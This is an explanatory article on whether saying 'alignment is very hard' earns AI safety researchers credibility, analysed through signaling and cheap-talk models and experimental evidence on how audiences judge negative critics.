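# Pessimism as a credibility signal among AI alignment researchers

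## The claim and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree widely about how hard this is. Some expect more or less ordinary engineering to be enough. Others are alignment pessimists, meaning they think it is very hard and that the field will probably not manage it in time. Some people in the communities where many of these researchers work argue that saying "alignment is very hard" earns a researcher trust, because it marks the speaker as serious and not beholden to AI companies. If that is right, researchers' public forecasts may be gloomier than their private ones.

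No known study directly measures the whole claim. There is evidence on parts of it, but much of that evidence is easy to misread because people use the same words for different things.

### Alignment, research agendas and p(doom)

Developers correct and check AI models largely through human supervision. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes the central worry, which is that people will not be able to supervise models reliably once they become superhuman. Researchers call the attempt to extend human oversight to such models "scalable oversight". A separate difficulty, which *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls inner alignment, is making sure that a model does not generalise from its training in misaligned ways.

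A research agenda is a line of research with a stated goal, such as scalable oversight or developing a method for working out from a model's internals what it is trying to do. The time to success of an agenda, or of the whole field, is the number of years it needs to reach its goal. Since nobody knows that number, a careful forecaster gives probabilities of success by different dates, such as 10% by 2030 and 35% by 2040.

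Much of the public argument uses a different quantity, p(doom), which is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as community shorthand and spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several meanings, including the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance over 80 to 200 years, and the chance of death given that someone builds superintelligence. Two estimates from autumn 2026 don't show which speaker is more pessimistic, because they cover different outcomes and periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), gave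 "maybe 20%" within a single year, but he was counting any AI misalignment bad enough to end normal life, including collateral damage from wars.

An honest person can hold more than one estimate of AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that his independent impression was above 50%, but that his estimate was 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Someone who heard one figure in public and the other in private might wrongly suspect him of misreporting his view.

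A high p(doom) is different from alignment pessimism, so a person's p(doom) is only an indirect guide to what they expect of alignment research. Someone can think alignment is close to hopeless and still give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop the dangerous systems from being built. Someone else can think alignment is quite tractable and still give a high p(doom) because they fear what people will do with obedient machines.

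### MIRI and the forums

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the organization best known for pessimism about alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years or so, Yudkowsky came to think that aligning such an AI with human values would be a real problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. Today MIRI holds that alignment is not on track to be solved before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI, that extinction is the default outcome, and that AI development should stop until there is a solution. Its critics and defenders disagree about whether this position is a sincere argument, a credibility signal, or a result of who joins the institute.

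Most of the dispute takes place on two websites. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, is the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose group interested in reasoning well under uncertainty. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a critical essay, traces the campaign against smarter-than-human AI to debates among academics and internet users that developed within these two movements. On both sites, people post under real names or pseudonyms, and readers vote on posts. The LessWrong post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reached 526 points. It marked the first anniversary of the bestselling book of the same title by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares.

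Reputation matters a good deal in the AI alignment community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close-knit networks with a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust, and they saw a risk of what they called epistemic monoculture. Such a community is a plausible place for credibility signals, which are statements or acts from which an audience infers that a speaker is competent, serious or unbiased. These observations do not show which statements serve as signals.

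### The label "doomer"

"Doomer" is a common but disputed term for a person with a high p(doom). *What is an "AI doomer"?* notes that the word is often pejorative and conflates very different views. One is that extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, which many researchers and the heads of AI companies accept. Another, held by Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, is that extinction is highly probable. The blogger Scott Alexander falls between them. He is a main opponent in Pinker's (2026) *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which attacks what Pinker calls AI doom, as opposed to AI safety. Yet the probabilities of extinction that Pinker cites from Alexander range from one in five to one in three, which means that Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive.

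Some people in the field use the word without malice, as shorthand for a cluster of beliefs like MIRI's. Others in the field object that it turns a belief, which should be open to evidence, into a group identity. The usual reply is that somebody will name a movement that spends millions of dollars on advocacy, and its members haven't agreed on a better name. "AI pessimist" is also an imperfect term, because several of the harshest critics of AI think the extinction scenario is nonsense.

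In politics, "doomer" is now mostly an insult. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) then collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted the posts of several dozen accounts into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates, one of which called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each line spiked right after the resignation. Johnston picked those accounts because they were pushing the attacks, so the counts show when the campaign surged but not how many people agreed with it. The advocates' opponents have a label too, as in the headline of Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

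### The four premises

Spelled out, the claim that pessimism distorts forecasts has four premises:

1. Audiences trust a researcher more for saying that alignment is very hard.
2. Researchers know this.
3. As a result their stated forecasts become gloomier, or the make-up of the field changes.
4. Nothing offsets the shift.

The claim can fail at any one of the four, and people rarely defend all of them together. King comes closest to stating it directly, writing that many people have started using a high p(doom) as an ingroup signal, and that this corrupts the discussion of actual probabilities. That covers the reward and its effect on what people say. But King labels the post "complete speculation", and its only example is a half-remembered joke on Twitter about a low p(doom) getting someone barred from "the EA cuddle pile". The post is useful as testimony from a participant, but it is far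 from a measurement.

Whether pessimism earns credibility depends first on the audience. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, by a writer far gloomier than most, complains that the safety community itself tolerates "doomerism" only as long as it does not break faith in progress. Outside that community, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A reader who agrees with Ball is unlikely to take a gloomy forecast as proof of distance from the companies, and may even take it as a sign of the opposite. For the claim to hold, the people whose opinions researchers care about must reward pessimism, and those people are probably colleagues, funders and employers more than the general public.

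The claim has two versions, and the premise that researchers know about the reward matters much more for the first. In that version, researchers shade their forecasts, meaning that they state a forecast that differs from their private one because of how others will receive it. They can't do this for a reward they haven't noticed. The second version is a selection effect, a distortion that comes from who joins the field, stays in it or gets a hearing. If an employer prefers pessimists, its staff grows more pessimistic whether or not any applicant knows about the preference, and every one of them may be reporting a sincere belief. So if researchers turn out to be unaware of any reward, the accusation of shading fails, leaving a weaker claim about the composition of the field.

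Researchers might also know that pessimism makes them seem more credible and still report their real forecasts. Other pressures favor optimism, such as well-paid jobs at companies that would like alignment to be manageable. If those pressures are at least as strong, public forecasts could be about right on average, or too optimistic.

### Belief, statement, mood and temperament

"Pessimism" has at least four senses in this debate: a belief about how hard alignment is, a public statement to that effect, a feeling of dread or despair about the subject, and a general tendency to expect the worst. These probably go together to some degree, since believing that everyone may die is bad for a person's mood, and a low mood can make a forecast gloomier. But a person can be pessimistic in one sense and not in another.

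Hubinger's reply to Coxon's resignation expressed a pessimistic belief about the state of the work without a pessimistic mood. He wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, that Anthropic still lacks a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that it may well not be on course to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Wennerberg complained that Hubinger passed on the risk of extinction like a fun bit of trivia, as if mentioning that a lot of Anthropic employees play *Magic: the Gathering*. Hubinger also didn't write as if he expected the worst of everything, since the same reply said that Anthropic was trying its best. A few lines on social media are thin evidence about anyone's inner life. Hubinger did make a public statement, but any example must include one, because outsiders can't identify a researcher who holds the belief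 and never voices it.

The forum post *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* shows the reverse. Its writer has a fairly low p(doom) and will accept a figure of 0.25 for the sake of discussion, but cannot feel doomed because of a number accepted out of politeness. The writer also reports being unusually detached, and would probably stay calm even if an asteroid were on its way. In this case, someone uses a pessimistic number without holding a pessimistic belief, out of humility about being wrong. Anyone looking for shading would need to rule out that motive.

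The claim about credibility concerns the gap between what alignment researchers believe and what they say, and who ends up in the field. Reports that these researchers seem depressed, or surprisingly cheerful, are not evidence for or against it.

### Which way the bias would run

People who make the claim sometimes say that pessimism leaves estimates "biased downward", but the direction depends on the quantity being estimated. Pessimism lowers the stated chance of success by a given date, and raises both the stated number of years needed and the stated p(doom). Suppose a researcher privately gives an agenda a 50% chance of success by 2036, but says 30% in public and puts the 50% mark at 2045. The stated probability for 2036 is then 20 points too low, and the stated time to success is nine years too long. Both figures measure the same distortion, and the word "downward" doesn't specify its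 size.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive estimate how much time alignment research has, not how much it needs. Wennerberg reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November 2026 that an AI able to match the researchers at an AI company would appear sometime in 2027. A person can accept that date and think alignment is fairly easy, or reject it and think alignment is nearly impossible. Whether alignment will be solved "in time" depends on both the time available and the time needed. Someone who thinks alignment needs fifteen more years will be an optimist if they expect advanced AI in thirty years and a pessimist if they expect it in three, even though their view of alignment is the same. MIRI's statement that alignment is "not on track" rests on the same comparison. So a researcher may become more pessimistic in public because AI is progressing faster,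 without any change in what people reward.

Pessimism can win a researcher credibility and still be accurate, just as a doctor who gives bad news plainly may win a patient's trust and be right about the illness. The EA Forum user Violet Hour argues that a pessimistic belief can be "convenient" to keep in one sense. Pessimists often say they would love to be wrong, and they surely mean it about the outcome, but they would be much less glad to learn that their reasoning had been bad all along, particularly if they pride themselves on reasoning well. A reply adds that some have an identity, a reputation or a career tied to the belief. Violet Hour expressly declines to conclude that pessimists make more errors than other people, and notes that there are also plenty of incentives towards rosier beliefs. To show that a reward for pessimism has biased the forecasts, one would have to find, beyond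 the reward itself, a gap between what researchers say and what they privately expect, or between what the field expects and what the evidence supports.

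## When a forecast can work as a signal

An audience can learn something about a speaker from a statement only if different kinds of speaker make it at different rates. If everybody in AI safety said that alignment is very hard, whatever they believed and whoever paid them, the audience would learn nothing about any of them from hearing it. So anyone who claims that pessimism earns trust has to explain why people with ties to an AI company would express it less often than people without such ties. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants, financial analysts and policy advisers, and their models apply to alignment with little change.

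### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) presents the classic signaling model. An employer can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone above a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

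Suppose the bar is 1.5 units. A less productive applicant who clears it ends up with 0.5 after costs, but would have had 1 without the education. A more productive applicant ends up with 1.25, and so gets the education. The employer's belief that educated applicants are better turns out to be correct, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Any bar between 1 and 2 has the same effect. The employer learns nothing from a bar below 1, which everybody clears, or above 2, which nobody does.

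A gloomy forecast can distinguish independent speakers from industry-friendly ones only if the industry-friendly ones stand to lose more by making it. A loss that is the same for everyone, such as a reputation for being bad company, doesn't separate the two groups, however large it is. The potential losses do differ somewhat, since an employee who says that the company's safety plans will fail may be risking a promotion, while a tenured academic isn't. But most speakers risk little more by making a gloomy forecast than by saying anything else. Resigning from a company, or giving up its shares, is a much better candidate for this kind of signal.

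### Cheap talk

By contrast, Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), a set of MIT course slides, defines cheap talk as a message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. It matters only by changing what the listener believes.

A forecast of when alignment will succeed is close to cheap talk. Someone who says in 2026 that there is a 10% chance of success by 2040 loses nothing by saying so, and nobody can show that the number was wrong for fourteen years. Even then, the outcome would be weak evidence about the forecast, because things with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. If the forecast is about extinction, nobody will be alive to credit the people who were right. A weather forecaster gets a result every day and has a meaningful track record within months. Alignment forecasts fall short of pure cheap talk because some employers punish candor and because part of what researchers predict can be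 checked sooner.

Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that it is sometimes worth believing, though it doesn't generally lead to good outcomes. How much it can convey depends on how far the interests of speaker and listener agree. Two friends arranging to meet have no reason to lie to each other, but Wolitzky notes that a speaker who wants the same response whatever the facts are can't convey anything. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore what they hear and speakers therefore have no reason to make it meaningful.

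Between these extremes, a forecast can convey some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a better-informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose a researcher's private estimate that alignment will succeed could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely, and the researcher wants listeners to believe a figure ten points below it, perhaps to get more funding for the problem. Listeners who know this won't take an exact number at face value. The researcher can credibly tell them only whether the estimate is above or below 70%, and they will assume the middle of the range they hear, which is 35% for "below" and 85% for "above". The dividing point is 70% because a researcher with exactly that estimate wants listeners to believe 60%, which is equally far from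 35% and 85%, and so has no reason to prefer either message.

Some researchers want to change people's beliefs about alignment. A researcher who wants to seem trustworthy may not, and could share all of the audience's goals, so one might expect that researcher to speak honestly.

### How an honest adviser ends up lying

Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) showed that shared goals don't guarantee honest advice. In its opening example, a social scientist advises a policy maker on affirmative action by race. The scientist isn't racist but has concluded that the policy is a bad way to address racism. A racist would also oppose it. If the scientist honestly advises against it, the policy maker will take the advice seriously but will also think the scientist more likely to be racist. A scientist who worries enough about this will recommend affirmative action anyway. Listeners who understand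 the pressure will then discount that recommendation, even when it is sincere.

The formal model has two rounds. In each round the world is in one of two states, 0 or 1, with equal odds. An adviser sees evidence that is usually right, and announces "0" or "1" to a decision maker. The decision maker doesn't know whether the adviser is good, meaning that the two of them want the same thing, or biased, meaning that the adviser always wants the decision pushed towards 1. After the decision the true state comes out, and the decision maker revises their opinion of the adviser before the next round. Morris works backwards from the end:

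1. In the last round nobody has a reputation left to protect. A good adviser tells the truth and a biased one says "1". The more the decision maker trusts the adviser, the more weight "1" carries, so both kinds of adviser want to enter this round with a good reputation.
2. In the first round, a biased adviser must say "1" more often than a good one does. Otherwise "1" would do no harm to anyone's reputation, and biased advisers would say it all the time.
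3. It follows that saying "1" lowers an adviser's reputation and saying "0" raises it. This holds even if "1" turns out to be correct.
4. A good adviser whose evidence points to 0 can tell the truth and gain by it. One whose evidence points to 1 has to choose between helping with this decision and being believed about the next one.
5. If the next decision matters enough compared with this one, the first round conveys no information at all.

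Morris assumes only that the good adviser in this model wants to be useful again later, not that the adviser is vain or wants a promotion. An alignment researcher could similarly say "hard" today so that people will listen to a more important warning later. Such a researcher would be shading the forecast, but with better motives than the accusation usually implies.

Step 5 also suggests that shading is more common in podcasts and surveys than in advice to a company about to release a dangerous model, because concern for reputation outweighs honesty when the current question is relatively unimportant.

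### The argument in numbers

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose alignment is equally likely to be "on track" or "hard". Of the people who speak about it, 70% are independent, and their evidence is right 80% of the time. The other 30% have ties to industry and always say "on track". The audience knows all these figures but can't tell which speakers are independent.

If independents report their evidence truthfully, half of them say "on track" and half say "hard". Independents who say "on track" are then 35% of all speakers, and tied speakers, who always say it, are another 30%. Hearing "on track" therefore lowers the chance that the speaker is independent from 70% to 54% (35 out of 65). Hearing "hard" raises it to 100%, because tied speakers never say it.

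Speakers who say alignment is on track seem less likely to be independent than if they had kept quiet, even if they prove right. Suppose that alignment later turns out to have been on track. Then 80% of the independents will have said so, but so will all of the tied speakers, so the chance that a speaker who said it is independent is 65%, up from 54% before the outcome was known. If alignment turns out to have been hard, the chance falls to 32%.

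Independents who have seen good news now have a reason to hide it. If half of them say "hard" instead, three quarters of all independents say "hard", although only half have evidence for it. A "hard" report from an independent is then right 60% of the time, down from 80%. Fewer independents also say "on track", so the audience gives a speaker who says it only a 37% chance of being independent.

The pressure to say "hard" grows as more independents shade their forecasts. While independents are truthful, one with good news who says "on track" instead of "hard" loses 46 points of reputation (54% against 100%). Once half of those with good news are shading, the loss is 63 points. Honesty also does less to inform the audience. A speaker with good news privately gives an 80% chance that alignment is on track. While independents are truthful, the audience puts that chance at 66% after hearing "on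 track" and 20% after hearing "hard", so the honest answer brings listeners 46 points closer to the speaker's view. Once half are shading, the audience's estimates are 61% and 40%, and the honest answer brings listeners only 21 points closer. Morris describes the same effect, in which a false statement misleads people less when they already half expect it to be false.

A third case, in which tied speakers also start saying "hard", is in the last row of the table.

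| Who says what | Chance that a speaker who says "on track" is independent | Chance that a speaker who says "hard" is independent | Chance that alignment is hard, given a "hard" report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independents are truthful; tied speakers always say "on track" | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Half of the independents with good news say "hard"; tied speakers always say "on track" | 37% | 100% | 60% |
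| Independents are truthful; tied speakers say "hard" half the time | 70% | 70% | 71% |

An audience that knows about the shading discounts "hard" reports by the right amount, so it isn't too pessimistic on average, but it has less information than it could have had. Morris proves the same for the general model. Shading would make people's beliefs too pessimistic only if they took the reports more or less at face value. Someone who simply counted the independents' reports would do that, and would find 75% of independents saying "hard" when only 50% have evidence pointing that way.

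### When industry says "hard" too

If independents are again truthful, but tied speakers say "hard" half the time regardless of the facts, both groups say "hard" equally often. The audience's belief that a speaker is independent therefore stays at 70% whichever word it hears, and an independent with good news loses no reputation by reporting it.

A little imitation weakens the signal much less. If tied speakers say "hard" one time in ten, hearing the word still raises the audience's belief that a speaker is independent to 92%. If they say it one time in four, the figure is 82%. If tied speakers *always* said "hard", the original figures would swap places, and optimists would look independent. Critics who believe that AI companies spread the extinction story themselves see the world roughly this way.

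Tied speakers have some reason to imitate independent ones, because a person who sounds independent today has more influence tomorrow. In Morris's model, a biased adviser who cares mostly about the future sometimes says the unwelcome thing, particularly when their reputation is middling and can change the most. In the example Morris works through, an adviser who cares equally about both rounds never does. Imitation that comes purely from this motive can't eliminate the reputational reward for saying the unwelcome thing, since a biased adviser would go back to saying "on track" as soon as it stopped hurting their reputation.

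People at AI companies may also say alignment is hard for reasons outside the model, most obviously because they believe it. Every statement like Hubinger's about Anthropic's lack of a plan makes "alignment is hard" weaker evidence of distance from the companies. This is true whether or not the speaker is sincere, because the audience's inference depends only on how often each group says it.

Morris weighs this drawback of suspicion of industry against some benefits. Suspicion can make biased advisers push their preferred advice less often, and it helps the audience learn who is biased. But good advisers may hold back what they know. Either the benefits or the drawback can be larger, so a reward for pessimism could in principle leave an audience better informed overall.

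### Wanting to look competent

Morris's adviser worries about seeming biased, but a forecaster may care more about seeming well informed. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who reports evidence of uncertain quality to an evaluator, who later compares the report with what happened. An expert who wants to look accurate generally won't just report the evidence, because surprising evidence is often bad evidence, and both the expert and the evaluator know this. If the evaluator expects honesty, then in the main cases the paper examines, the expert does better by leaning towards what everyone already expected.

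With only two possible reports, the model gives an exact boundary. If evidence is right 80% of the time, as in the example above, researchers can report honestly as long as the shared starting belief that alignment is hard lies between 20% and 80%. Suppose it is 85%. Someone who sees good news should lower their estimate to 59%, but "hard" is still the report more likely to prove correct, so the audience never hears the good news.

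In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) calculated how strongly forecasters are tempted to shade a numerical forecast toward the consensus. Suppose the field expects alignment to succeed around 2050, one researcher's private evidence points to 2034, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 2042. If the audience assumes honesty, the researcher looks best when it infers that the private evidence pointed to 2042, so the researcher forecasts 2046, halfway between 2042 and 2050. This cuts the disagreement with the field from eight years to four. An audience that understands this will stop taking the forecasts literally, and in equilibrium they become vaguer but not biased toward earlier or later dates.

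In Morris's theory, the direction of the pressure depends on whom the audience suspects, while in Ottaviani and Sørensen's it depends on what the audience already believes. Both theories predict extra pessimism in a community where most people distrust the companies and think alignment is hard, so finding it there wouldn't tell us which theory explains it. An AI company whose staff mostly expect to solve the problem would be a better test, because the wish to look competent should push forecasts there towards optimism.

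Competition can reverse this pull towards the expected answer. When only the best forecaster wins a prize, as in some newspaper contests, forecasters gain little from being right along with everyone else, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that they then exaggerate their differences from the crowd. They cite studies of professional forecasters whose errors fit this pattern better than herding. A researcher who hopes to be remembered as the only one who predicted the outcome has a similar motive, which could produce extreme optimism as easily as extreme pessimism.

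### Do people behave like this?

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested the competence model in a laboratory with 94 participants. A "reporter" saw the color of a ball's shell, blue or orange, and sent a report to an "evaluator", who then saw the color of the core hidden inside. The ball came from either an informative urn, in which shell and core always matched, or an uninformative one, in which the shell's color was unrelated to the core's. The evaluator judged how likely the ball was to have come from the informative urn, and the reporter earned more the higher that judgment was. Blue cores were always more common, and reporters could misreport only by calling an orange shell blue.

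Reporters chose to be honest 49% of the time when six cores in ten were blue, where honesty could be an equilibrium, and 37% of the time when eight in ten were blue, where it couldn't. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but reporters misreported more in the first case than one might have hoped. About 30% of them were mostly honest in both conditions, including the one where honesty cost them money. In another version, a computer played the evaluator and treated every report as honest, and reporters learned to tell the truth when six cores in ten were blue.

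The closest test of Morris's kind of pressure comes from college campuses. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, found that students worried about their image state different views on sensitive political topics in public than in private, and that their public statements are less informative. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, puts the loss of information at 30 to 50%. That figure can't safely be applied to alignment, where a wrong-sounding answer is probably much less embarrassing than one on race or gender, but the study does show the mechanism working outside games with colored balls.

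### What the argument needs, and what breaks it

The example about alignment describes real researchers only if three conditions hold, and each can fail. The audience must know which way industry ties would bias a speaker, the audience must be unable to check the speaker's evidence, and the speaker must care more about reputation than about giving an accurate answer on this occasion.

Repeated, checkable forecasts weaken the second condition. If the audience scored speakers in the example on many such questions, truthful independents would be right 80% of the time and tied speakers 50%. Independents who hid half of their good news would visibly lower their score to 65%. Researchers can make repeated forecasts about narrow questions, such as whether a certain method will catch a deliberately planted flaw in a model by next summer, but not about whether alignment as a whole gets solved. In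 Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari similarly advises people who rely on experts to judge them by how accurate their statements turn out to be.

Repetition alone may not be enough to keep speakers honest. When Morris extended the model to an endless series of rounds, a good adviser would still lie in some cases. In the example, a truthful independent will sooner or later have bad news to report, and saying "hard" will then clear them of suspicion. But a patient speaker whom few people trust may prefer to say "hard" now, even without believing it, so that every later forecast is taken seriously. A speaker's record helps only if the audience rewards accuracy itself.

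Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast is a more direct way to make it credible. Morris's result applies to "soft" information, such as an expert's overall impression, which nobody else can inspect. If the adviser can prove what the evidence was, concern for reputation can keep the adviser honest. An alignment researcher who releases the experiment behind an optimistic claim gives readers something to judge besides the researcher's motives. This helps less with the hardest part of the question, which is how far results on today's models will carry over to much more capable ones, because that remains largely a matter of judgment.

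Some people also like telling the truth for its own sake. Morris notes that such an adviser is more likely to be distinguishable from a biased one, because the honest adviser values honesty even when nobody believes it. The reporters who stayed honest at their own expense in the laboratory may have been such people, and a field whose members pride themselves on careful reasoning might attract more of them than average.

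Finally, the audience may suspect bias in both directions. Suppose the 30% of tied speakers are replaced with 15% who always say "on track" and 15% who always say "hard", perhaps because their careers depend on the danger. A speaker who says either word then still has a 70% chance of being independent, so honest speakers can say what they think. A researcher facing two audiences, one worried about industry money and the other about professional alarmists, is in a similar position, since what pleases the first will put off the second. But Morris warns that this result depends on speakers having only two things to say. When they can choose any point on a scale, suspicion of bias in both directions encourages them to move towards the middle. A researcher who privately puts the chance of success at 5%, or at 95%, would then have a reason to say something closer to 50%.

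## Whether pessimism earns trust

In theory, an audience can reward pessimism or optimism with more trust, or favor neither, depending on whom it suspects and what it already believes. No known study has tested how people in AI safety respond. The closest experiments concern book reviews, divorce statistics and patients facing surgery. The only evidence from within the field is testimony, which is mixed.

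### Do harsh critics seem smarter?

The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested something close to the claim in *Brilliant but Cruel* (Amabile, 1983). Participants in two studies read excerpts from positive and negative book reviews and rated the reviewers. Some excerpts came from real reviews, and Amabile had edited others to reverse their slant without changing their content. Participants liked the negative reviewers less but thought them more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had found the positive review better and more forceful.

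People may act on this without putting it into words. In a chapter of *Creativity at Work* (Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020), Justin Berg pairs the result with two earlier experiments by Amabile and Glazebrook, in which people judged others' work more harshly if the experimenters had made them feel insecure about their intellectual standing or if they expected a higher-status audience. Berg calls the combination a "cruelty incentive". A newcomer to AI safety who posts on a forum full of well-known researchers is in much the same position as those participants.

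Harsh critics may not deserve the credit they get. In one study, Berg asked circus professionals to predict how much audiences would like new acts. Managers judged the acts more harshly than creators did, but were worse at predicting how other people's acts would do, and no better than laypeople. However, performers want to be liked and a superintelligence may not care, so judging generously could improve forecasts about circus acts but worsen forecasts about superintelligence.

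Amabile's result only partly supports the claim about alignment, because she measured how competent and likeable the critics seemed, but not whether they seemed unbiased. A reader can think a critic is brilliant and still suspect a grudge. A negative book review is also more like a researcher saying that a colleague's agenda won't work than like a researcher saying that alignment is hard, which criticizes nobody in particular.

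A much larger body of data from outside the laboratory suggests, however, that harshness doesn't impress readers. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009), in *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities*, examined more than four million reviews of about 675,000 books on Amazon's American site, where shoppers can vote on whether a review was helpful. Reviews that rated a book somewhat below its average were judged less helpful than those that rated it somewhat above. To check that the negative reviews weren't simply less well written, the researchers compared several thousand pairs of nearly identical reviews, each posted by someone under two different books. The copy whose star rating was closer to its book's average tended to get more helpful votes.

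Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues explain the votes with a simple model in which people find a review helpful if its rating is close to their own opinion. Most readers of most books are fairly pleased with them, so slightly positive reviews do well. The pattern was similar in Britain and Germany, but in Japan negative reviews of divisive books did better than elsewhere. These findings suggest that when people publicly approve of something, agreement matters more than severity. They don't contradict Amabile outright, since a shopper could find a reviewer clever and the review useless.

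### Expert peers

Alignment researchers mostly want the respect of other experts, who can judge an argument for themselves and may have less need for cues such as harshness. The closest evidence on such experts comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) had 7,740 participants in the 2022 conference rate the quality of reviews of submitted papers on a seven-point scale. Ratings from people who hadn't written the paper under review showed no strong trend for or against negative reviews.

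Irrelevant cues did sway these experts. In a randomized part of the study, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, from an average of 268 words to 755, and the padded versions scored about half a point higher. If harshness impressed machine learning researchers as much as padding does, the study would probably have shown some sign of it. But the evidence on harshness is weaker, because it comes from a plot without controls. If the negative reviews were worse on average, their lower quality could have hidden a bonus for negativity.

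Authors reacted differently to reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of reviews that were similar in length and that non-authors had rated about equally. In each pair, one review recommended acceptance and the other rejection. Authors scored the rejecting review 1.4 points lower. An alignment researcher who calls a colleague's agenda hopeless can expect a similar reception from that colleague, who may well sit on the next hiring committee. Saying only that alignment is very hard is safer, and can even flatter people who have chosen to work on it.

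### Whether people believe bad news more

Pessimists might also gain trust because people find bad news more believable. Hilbig (2009), in *Sad, thus true*, asked people whether statements were true, wording the same fact either negatively or positively. For example, the negative version of one statement was that 20% of marriages end in divorce within ten years, and the positive version was that 80% last ten years or longer. In three experiments, people were more inclined to believe the negative version.

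Hilbig's finding is hard to use as evidence that researchers shade their forecasts, because the effect comes from negative wording. "Alignment has a 70% chance of failing by 2040" is the same forecast as "alignment has a 30% chance of success by 2040". If the effect applies here, a researcher can sound more believable by choosing the first wording, so it gives them no reason to misstate the probability.

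The tendency to believe negative statements more readily than positive ones may not apply to pessimism about AI. Jaffé and Greifeneder (2020), in *Negative Is True Here and Now*, started from a theory that people give good news more weight when the subject feels remote. They asked German speakers to judge statistics about Germany and about faraway countries such as Peru and Ghana. In the first study, 58 participants judged 56% of the negative statements true and 44% of the positive ones, and distance made no difference to the gap. In the second study, the bias appeared for Germany and tended to reverse for distant countries, but the researchers had chosen the statements partly because they showed that pattern in the first study. A third, preregistered study again found that distance mattered, with participants slightly more likely to believe bad news about Germany and good news about other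 countries.

Whether alignment counts as remote probably depends on the listener. Someone who expects superintelligence next year may treat a forecast about it as near, but to most other people it is remote. Jaffé and Greifeneder varied only geographic distance, so applying their findings to distant times relies on their theory.

*Negative or Negated, Thus True?* (2021) reports five studies that tried to separate the effect of unfavorable content on belief from the effect of words like "not". Both seemed to play some part, but negation had the more consistent effect. If so, people might believe "alignment won't fail" nearly as much as "alignment won't work".

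The strongest evidence that negative opinions carry extra weight among experts comes from research funding. In *Negativity Bias*, Roberto (2022) discusses field experiments by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, in which 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects competing for more than $250,000. The experimenters showed evaluators other people's scores, arranged to be higher or lower than their own, and let them revise. Lower scores influenced the evaluators more than higher ones, and Lane and colleagues concluded that sharing opinions can make experts' funding decisions more conservative.

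On a panel choosing among alignment agendas, one pessimist could hurt a proposal's chances more than one enthusiast could help them. That would give pessimists influence, but not necessarily trust. The panel may follow the pessimist because rejecting a good project is less embarrassing than funding a bad one, even if the other members don't think the pessimist is any wiser or more honest than they are.

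### People also recommend optimism

Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008), in *Prescribed Optimism*, found that people recommend optimism, which suggests that pessimism isn't generally admired. They gave 383 participants short stories about a financial investment, an application for an academic award, an operation or a dinner party. One group said what kind of prediction the person in the story ought to make, on a scale from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). Their average was 1.12, and almost twice as many chose "moderately optimistic" as chose "accurate". Other participants said what the person would predict, or what they themselves would, and both averaged 0.82. So participants expected predictions to be too optimistic already, and recommended slightly more optimism than they expected.

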